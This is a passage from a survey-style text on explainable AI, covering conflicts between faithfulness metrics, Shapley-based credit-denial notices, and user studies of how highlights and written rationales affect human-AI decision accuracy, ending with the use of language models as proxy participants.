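Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disputes between faithfulness metrics are of this kind. To prove that the metrics can conflict, they use a model with four features, each present or absent. The model outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The table compares three explanations, here called P, Q and R.

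Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict such changes. If *φ* is the list of scores, *s* the model's output and *I* a change to the input *x*, then

infidelity = average of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])².

In this example, each change removes one feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

| Explanation | Scores for features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
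|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. P has a perfect infidelity score because its attributions are exactly the effects of removing one feature at a time. But its top two features, 1 and 2, depend on the others and produce an output of only 1 by themselves, so P does badly on sufficiency. Q has the best sufficiency because its top two features alone produce an output of 7. R has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 and 2, and the output falls from 20 to 1. The model is deterministic and all nine scores are exact, so measurement error can't explain the conflict.

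Shanklin and colleagues break each metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to use (the comparison), what counts as a good response from the model (the assessment), and how to combine the results (the aggregation).

| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Small squared error in the predicted change | Average |
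| Comprehensiveness | The text without the selected words | Large fall in output | None needed |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected words | Small fall in output | None needed |

They describe eight metrics in this way and conclude that all eight share the idea that an explanation is faithful if its claim matches the model's behaviour, but differ in what that claim is. An explanation consisting of "truly" and "superb" could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Neither the list of words nor the general requirement that explanations be accurate determines which meaning is correct.

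The metrics share an idea partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. Their framework admits only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which excludes retraining tests such as ROAR. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would disagree about what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a view is possible, but the eight metrics can't show how common it is.

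### Credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply this analysis to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the regulation requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are supposed to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

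Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed generating the reasons by grouping related features into factors, such as credit history, and comparing the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile. They use Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ranking notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, a metric of whether replacing more of the named factors goes with larger changes in the score.

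The setting helps justify the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so it should compare the applicant with someone who barely qualified. The official interpretation gives a similar example, using applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Comparing an applicant with that profile could produce reasons that have little to do with reaching the threshold.

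Attributions are harder to judge when features have joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

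Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when the penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting just one then changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice counts against the Shapley ranking here but does not supply a rule to replace it. They examine only the comparison in detail and leave the assessment and aggregation to later work.

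### Whether better tests can find the right metric

Other researchers treat the conflict between metrics as a problem that better testing could solve. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, evaluate the metrics themselves to identify reliable estimators of explanation quality. Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity has the same purpose. Any such test is itself a metric, so its validity needs checking too. Diagnosticity, for example, gives higher ratings to metrics that score real attributions above random ones, although some methods' attributions may be no more faithful than random scores.

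Shanklin and colleagues reply that showing how reliable a metric is doesn't establish that it measures the right thing. They accept that tests can settle some disputes, for example when two researchers agree on which altered inputs matter and differ only in how to approximate them. Those researchers can test which approximation is more accurate.

Known-answer tests can also rule out some metrics regardless of context. When a single planted token determines the label, removing it should destroy the prediction, and keeping only that token should preserve it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should then both rank an explanation that identifies the token highest, and a metric that ranks another explanation higher fails the test. But because the two metrics should agree in this case, the test can't help choose between them when they conflict.

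Planting more complicated features wouldn't remove the difficulty. In the credit example, the formula is completely known, yet there are reasonable arguments for two different notices. Better tests can detect a notice that misdescribes the formula, but choosing between two accurate descriptions depends on what the applicant needs to know.

That gives lenders some freedom, which they could misuse. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that ambiguity lets companies pick explanations that are hard to contest. A lender who tries several metrics and reports the one that favours its notices could always find some purpose to justify that choice afterwards. The justification is more credible if, before scoring any notices, the lender publishes the reference profile, how it treats joint effects, and its reasons for both.

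## Whether plausible explanations help people work with AI

The practical case for plausible explanations is that people judge advice partly by whether the reasons for it make sense. If an AI's reasons look sensible when its advice is right and odd when it is wrong, a person can use them to decide when to follow it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung. A doctor who notices this has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

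A calculation shows what this benefit depends on. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person accepts its advice whenever the highlighted words look sensible and otherwise decides alone, with 60% accuracy.

| Highlights look sensible in | Advice accepted | Right after accepting | Right after deciding alone | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all cases | 90 | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| 90% of cases where the AI is right, 30% where it is wrong | 78 | 72 | 13.2 | 85.2 |

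With highlights that look sensible in 90% of all cases, the team does worse than the AI alone. Jin, Li and Hamarneh proved that a team can't beat its better member when plausibility is unrelated to correctness, as is the case here. With the other highlights, which look sensible in only 78% of cases, the team beats the AI by 5.2 cases. A researcher who picked the method with the higher average plausibility would pick the worse one for this team.

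The whole difference comes from the 20 cases where the AI is wrong. If 14 of them have odd highlights, the person rejects that advice and gets 8.4 of those cases right on average. If only two do, she gets 1.2 right. Odd highlights on good advice also reduce the number she gets right, because she replaces a right answer with her own guess. If highlights look sensible in 90% of the cases where the AI is right, the team beats the AI alone only if they look sensible in fewer than about 73% of the cases where it is wrong.

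Fok and Weld believe explanations seldom separate right advice from wrong advice this well, because an AI often makes a bad decision for a credible reason.

### Highlights on hotel, book and beer reviews

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Some participants saw words highlighted by LIME, some saw randomly highlighted words, and some saw two similar reviews as examples. Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of book and beer reviews with an AI's help. The explanations supported the AI's preferred label, supported both labels, or switched between these two formats. In another condition, experts supplied the explanations.

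Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed both experiments in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. The table shows how much each explanation changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reviews | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | LIME highlights | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotels | Similar examples | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotels | Random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
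| Books | For the preferred label | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Books | Written by experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer | For the preferred label | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer | For both labels | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Beer | Written by experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The expert explanations, the closest here to human rationales, made no measurable difference. On the hotel reviews, random highlights helped nearly as much as real ones, and the two intervals overlap too much to show that the real ones were better.

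Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive, so something else must explain the improvement. Fok and Weld point out that in studies of this kind the AI was much more accurate than the people, who could improve just by trusting it more. In the calculation above, suppose that highlights of any kind raise the share of advice the person accepts from 50% to 85%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Her accuracy then rises from 70% to 77%, even though she is no better at spotting errors. Random highlights might also make people read more carefully, and the reanalysis can't separate this effect from that of greater trust.

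Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two experiments to how much an explanation could have helped in each. They compare the best score anyone could get without looking at individual cases with the score of an ideal reasoner who uses everything in the input. If the difference is close to zero, no explanation could be expected to help much. In a medical example, ordering a biopsy earns 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one earns 0.5. Using hospital records, they estimate that the ideal reasoner gains about 0.12 points per patient, roughly a quarter of the starting score.

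They also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the AI's prediction adds nothing for the ideal reasoner, who could work it out herself. It can help real people only because they miss information or use it badly. On the hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured about a fifth of the available gain, so they had a lot of room to improve. On the book and beer reviews, almost none of the explanations contained information about the right label that people weren't already using.

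Guo and colleagues say that their analysis would have predicted the poor results on sentiment if run beforehand. They ran it afterwards, so the claim still needs to be tested on a new experiment. The analysis also doesn't explain why the random highlights raised accuracy by seven points even though they contained no information.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the path, she can check the answer in seconds. (A path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit, so the check works in one direction only.)

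Highlighted words can sometimes serve the same purpose. If the question is where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm, the reader has her answer. Highlights are less useful for judging sentiment. Fok and Weld describe a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels it positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what the AI used, but the reader still has to read the review to find out whether praise or criticism wins.

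Fok and Weld's survey covers 29 combinations of study and task. In five, they judge that people could verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In another 21, they judge that people couldn't verify the answer, and the team never outperformed both members. In the remaining three, including Bansal and colleagues' sentiment task, the team outperformed both members, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were published. None of the five successes with verifiable answers used feature attribution. Four used written rationales, and the other was the maze task.

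On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because a made-up justification is good enough if the reader can check it. Guo and colleagues disagree that explanations help only through verification. A signal that the AI is unreliable can prompt someone to rely on their own knowledge, even if it doesn't show whether the answer is right. The odd highlights in the calculation at the start of this section are one such signal.

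Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They imagine two people who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal when it is right. Both rely on it almost perfectly. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so their teams reach 82% and 55%. A reliance score therefore can't replace measuring the team's accuracy. They would prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than her.

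### Human and machine highlights in a reading task

Highlights should work well for questions about a short passage, since one sentence is usually enough to answer them. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with human highlights, integrated gradients and a version of LRP designed for transformers. They first had 40 people answer questions and either highlight the words that supported their answers or explain their answers in writing. People highlighted about 15 words on average, so the researchers showed only the 15 top-scoring words from each machine method.

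A new group of 136 people then judged whether answers were right. Each person saw one type of explanation and eight answers, four right and four wrong. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. The table covers the groups that saw highlights and their control group.

| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| No highlights | 79.2% |
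| LRP | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |

People rated the human highlights more helpful than integrated gradients by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and needed less time with them. Yet the group with integrated gradients judged correctly most often, so a helpfulness rating can't replace a measurement of accuracy. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the differences in accuracy aren't statistically significant, so the results don't show that plausible highlights do harm.

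How accurately people judged the AI's answers depended far more on whether the AI was right than on the type of explanation. Across all nine groups, including those with written explanations, people judged 95% of the right answers correctly but only 52% of the wrong ones. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and LRP highlighted the words "posthumously declared". The passage does say he was posthumously declared the founder, but the title was Khagan. The highlight shows only that the phrase is in the passage, so it doesn't confirm the answer. The passages were also only 125 to 175 words long, so highlights could save little reading.

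People rated explanations of right answers as better and more helpful than explanations of wrong ones. But they gave these ratings after deciding whether the answer was right, and may have rated an explanation lower because they had already rejected the answer. The ratings therefore may not show the link between plausibility and correctness that the team calculation requires. Pafla and colleagues suspect a similar effect, which they call explanation confirmation bias, where people approve of a highlight because it matches what they would have highlighted.

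They also found that people who trusted the AI less made more correct judgements (a correlation of −0.38). Distrust was reasonable, since the AI was wrong half the time. But the researchers measured trust at the end, and people who had spotted the AI's mistakes may have lost trust because of them, so the correlation doesn't show that trust caused the errors.

### Highlights and written reasons from GPT-4

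In the experiments on sentiment and reading, people could often do the tasks without help. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a harder judgement, whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Good praise is specific and credits the student's effort. Each of the 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers completed 20 cases in each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied the labels, the written reasons and the highlights, which are words it selected when prompted rather than attributions.

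The researchers picked cases so that the AI labeled 80% of them correctly. The table averages the two groups' accuracy and error rates but lists their times per case separately, with the tutors' first.

| Condition | Accuracy | Wrong decisions when the AI is wrong | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 72% | 71% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and highlights | 73% | 72% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
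| Label and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 75% | 78% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Accepting every label would have scored 80%, but neither group's average reached that in any condition. Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy, but both made people much slower. Written reasons made people follow wrong labels about six percentage points more often, while highlights made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues report that written reasons also led people to reject fewer right labels. One would expect both effects if reasons simply make advice more persuasive.

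Trained tutors did slightly worse overall than crowdworkers because they more often overrode correct labels. The researchers had arranged for the first five labels in each condition to be correct so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI, and this may have encouraged over-reliance.

The "No AI" row also shows a weakness in the team calculation, which assumes that a person is equally accurate whether or not the AI is wrong. Here, people deciding alone were wrong in 53% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with their usual error rate of 29%. Cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. If the person in the calculation is still 60% accurate overall but only 40% accurate where the AI errs, the better set of highlights gives the team 82.8 correct cases instead of 85.2, because a person who rejects wrong advice is less likely to replace it with the right answer.

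### How people misread highlights

A reader can also misread an accurate heat map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words coloured in different strengths of red. They asked the workers to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. They assigned the colours at random, so a word's colour was unrelated to its meaning or length. If people judged importance by colour alone, nothing else about the word should have affected their 7,500 ratings.

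Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the session. People also judged a word's colour relative to the other words in the sentence. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because she couldn't see why a full stop would matter.

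Two further experiments confirmed the effect of word length. One used a fact-checking task with 25 German speakers, and the other used real integrated gradients scores with 60 people. The other effects were less consistent. For example, sentiment had a significant effect only in the original experiment, though the German one couldn't test it.

These distortions make an explanation seem more plausible than it is. If a classifier relied on the comma in "A slow start, but the acting is truly superb", and a faithful heat map coloured the comma as strongly as "superb", most readers would probably still think "superb" mattered more. They would then miss the classifier's worrying reliance on the comma. Schuff and colleagues found that showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length, and that adjusting the colours for predicted misreadings reduced the drift over a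 session.

### Varying correctness while the heat maps look alike

In most of these experiments, people could use their own knowledge of the task, so it is hard to tell what they learned from the explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept people from relying on such knowledge. They gave 200 people a forward simulation task, which involves predicting a model's output with the help of its explanations.

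Each case was a wavy line of 200 points. The researchers generated a random line and added a peak for class A or a valley for class B, 30 points wide, at a random position. The random line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily find the one that determined the class. A heat map marked the part of the line the supposed AI had used. It didn't show the class, so people still had to look at the line and work out the rule. There was no AI, so the researchers could set the correctness of the explanations exactly.

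They did this by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. The heat maps otherwise looked the same in all four groups. Each person saw only one level of overlap. They predicted the AI's answer in 20 practice cases, seeing the correct answer after each prediction, and in 20 test cases without that feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards, people described the rule they thought the AI used.

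| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of ten percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 cases.

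| Comparison | Change in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful fall |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful fall |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful fall |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No meaningful difference |

The inconclusive result leaves open whether an 85% correct explanation is as good as a perfect one or clearly worse, so it is not evidence that small errors are harmless. Baer and colleagues note that real attribution methods could plausibly differ in correctness by this much.

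They interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy at 70% was already within five points of chance, so it had little room to fall. The drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also about the same size. A steady decline to chance would fit the averages equally well.

With fully correct heat maps, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the test cases right, and many others did no better than chance, a split that the average scores don't show. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. When asked about the rule, 23 of the 200 people described only the coloured regions and not the line.

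Some people also predicted well without being able to describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heat maps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without knowing why it worked, or may have been unable to put an abstract shape into words.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but otherwise mostly showed almost no correlation. People therefore can't be expected to notice and report a misleading explanation.

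This is the best evidence in this section that an explanation's correctness affects what people learn, because the researchers changed correctness while keeping the appearance fixed. But the experiment covers only one simple rule and one kind of error, a sideways shift, while real attributions are more often scattered. Because every group had a heat map, the experiment can't show whether the 70% heat maps were useless or drew people away from the right place. The percentages measure overlap with the true region, so a correctness of 70% corresponds to an F1 of 0.70 and an intersection over union of about 0.54, but it can't be compared with a comprehensiveness of 0.70.

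### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of human participants. Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict other models' answers, and Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-14B judge from explanations whether a classifier had been trained on toxic comments. Such results apply to people only if the models respond to explanations as people do.

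In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published studies for 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. People in the original studies had used explanations to improve a classifier, learn a rule, decide when to rely on an AI, choose what to do after a loan refusal, or decide whether to watch a film. For each study, Kenny and colleagues checked whether the models put the explanations in the same order as people did. In the loan study, this meant checking whether the models shared people's tendency to prefer plans that required smaller changes.

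The rank correlation averaged 0.65 across all models and studies, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These figures should be interpreted cautiously because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order has a one in two chance of scoring at least 0.5 in those studies.

In the reliance study, people classified individuals' incomes most accurately when the AI showed them similar examples, less accurately without AI, and least accurately when it showed saliency scores. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with this order, but only four reproduced it exactly. Nine had a correlation of 0.5, which means they swapped one neighbouring pair. If that pair was "no AI" and "saliency", a researcher relying on the model would conclude that saliency scores help people, when they had actually made people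 less accurate.

The same study had a text task, identifying occupations from biographies. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could make little difference, and Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. They advise extra caution with text classification in general, where researchers most often use word attributions and human rationales.

The models also received attribution scores as written numbers, so they can't reproduce the misreadings Schuff and colleagues found that come from the size of a coloured box. The confidence intervals for the correlations also leave out uncertainty in the human rankings. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, for example, 200 people weren't enough to establish whether 85% correct explanations are worse than perfect ones, so a model would have no reliable human ranking of the two to match.

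Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 responses from a model. At that size, the models reproduced on average 93.4% of the comparisons in their own full results, so their rankings are fairly reliable, but their validity must still be judged against what people do. Kenny and colleagues therefore recommend the models as a supplement to human studies, for instance to narrow down a list of explanation methods before testing the most promising ones on people.
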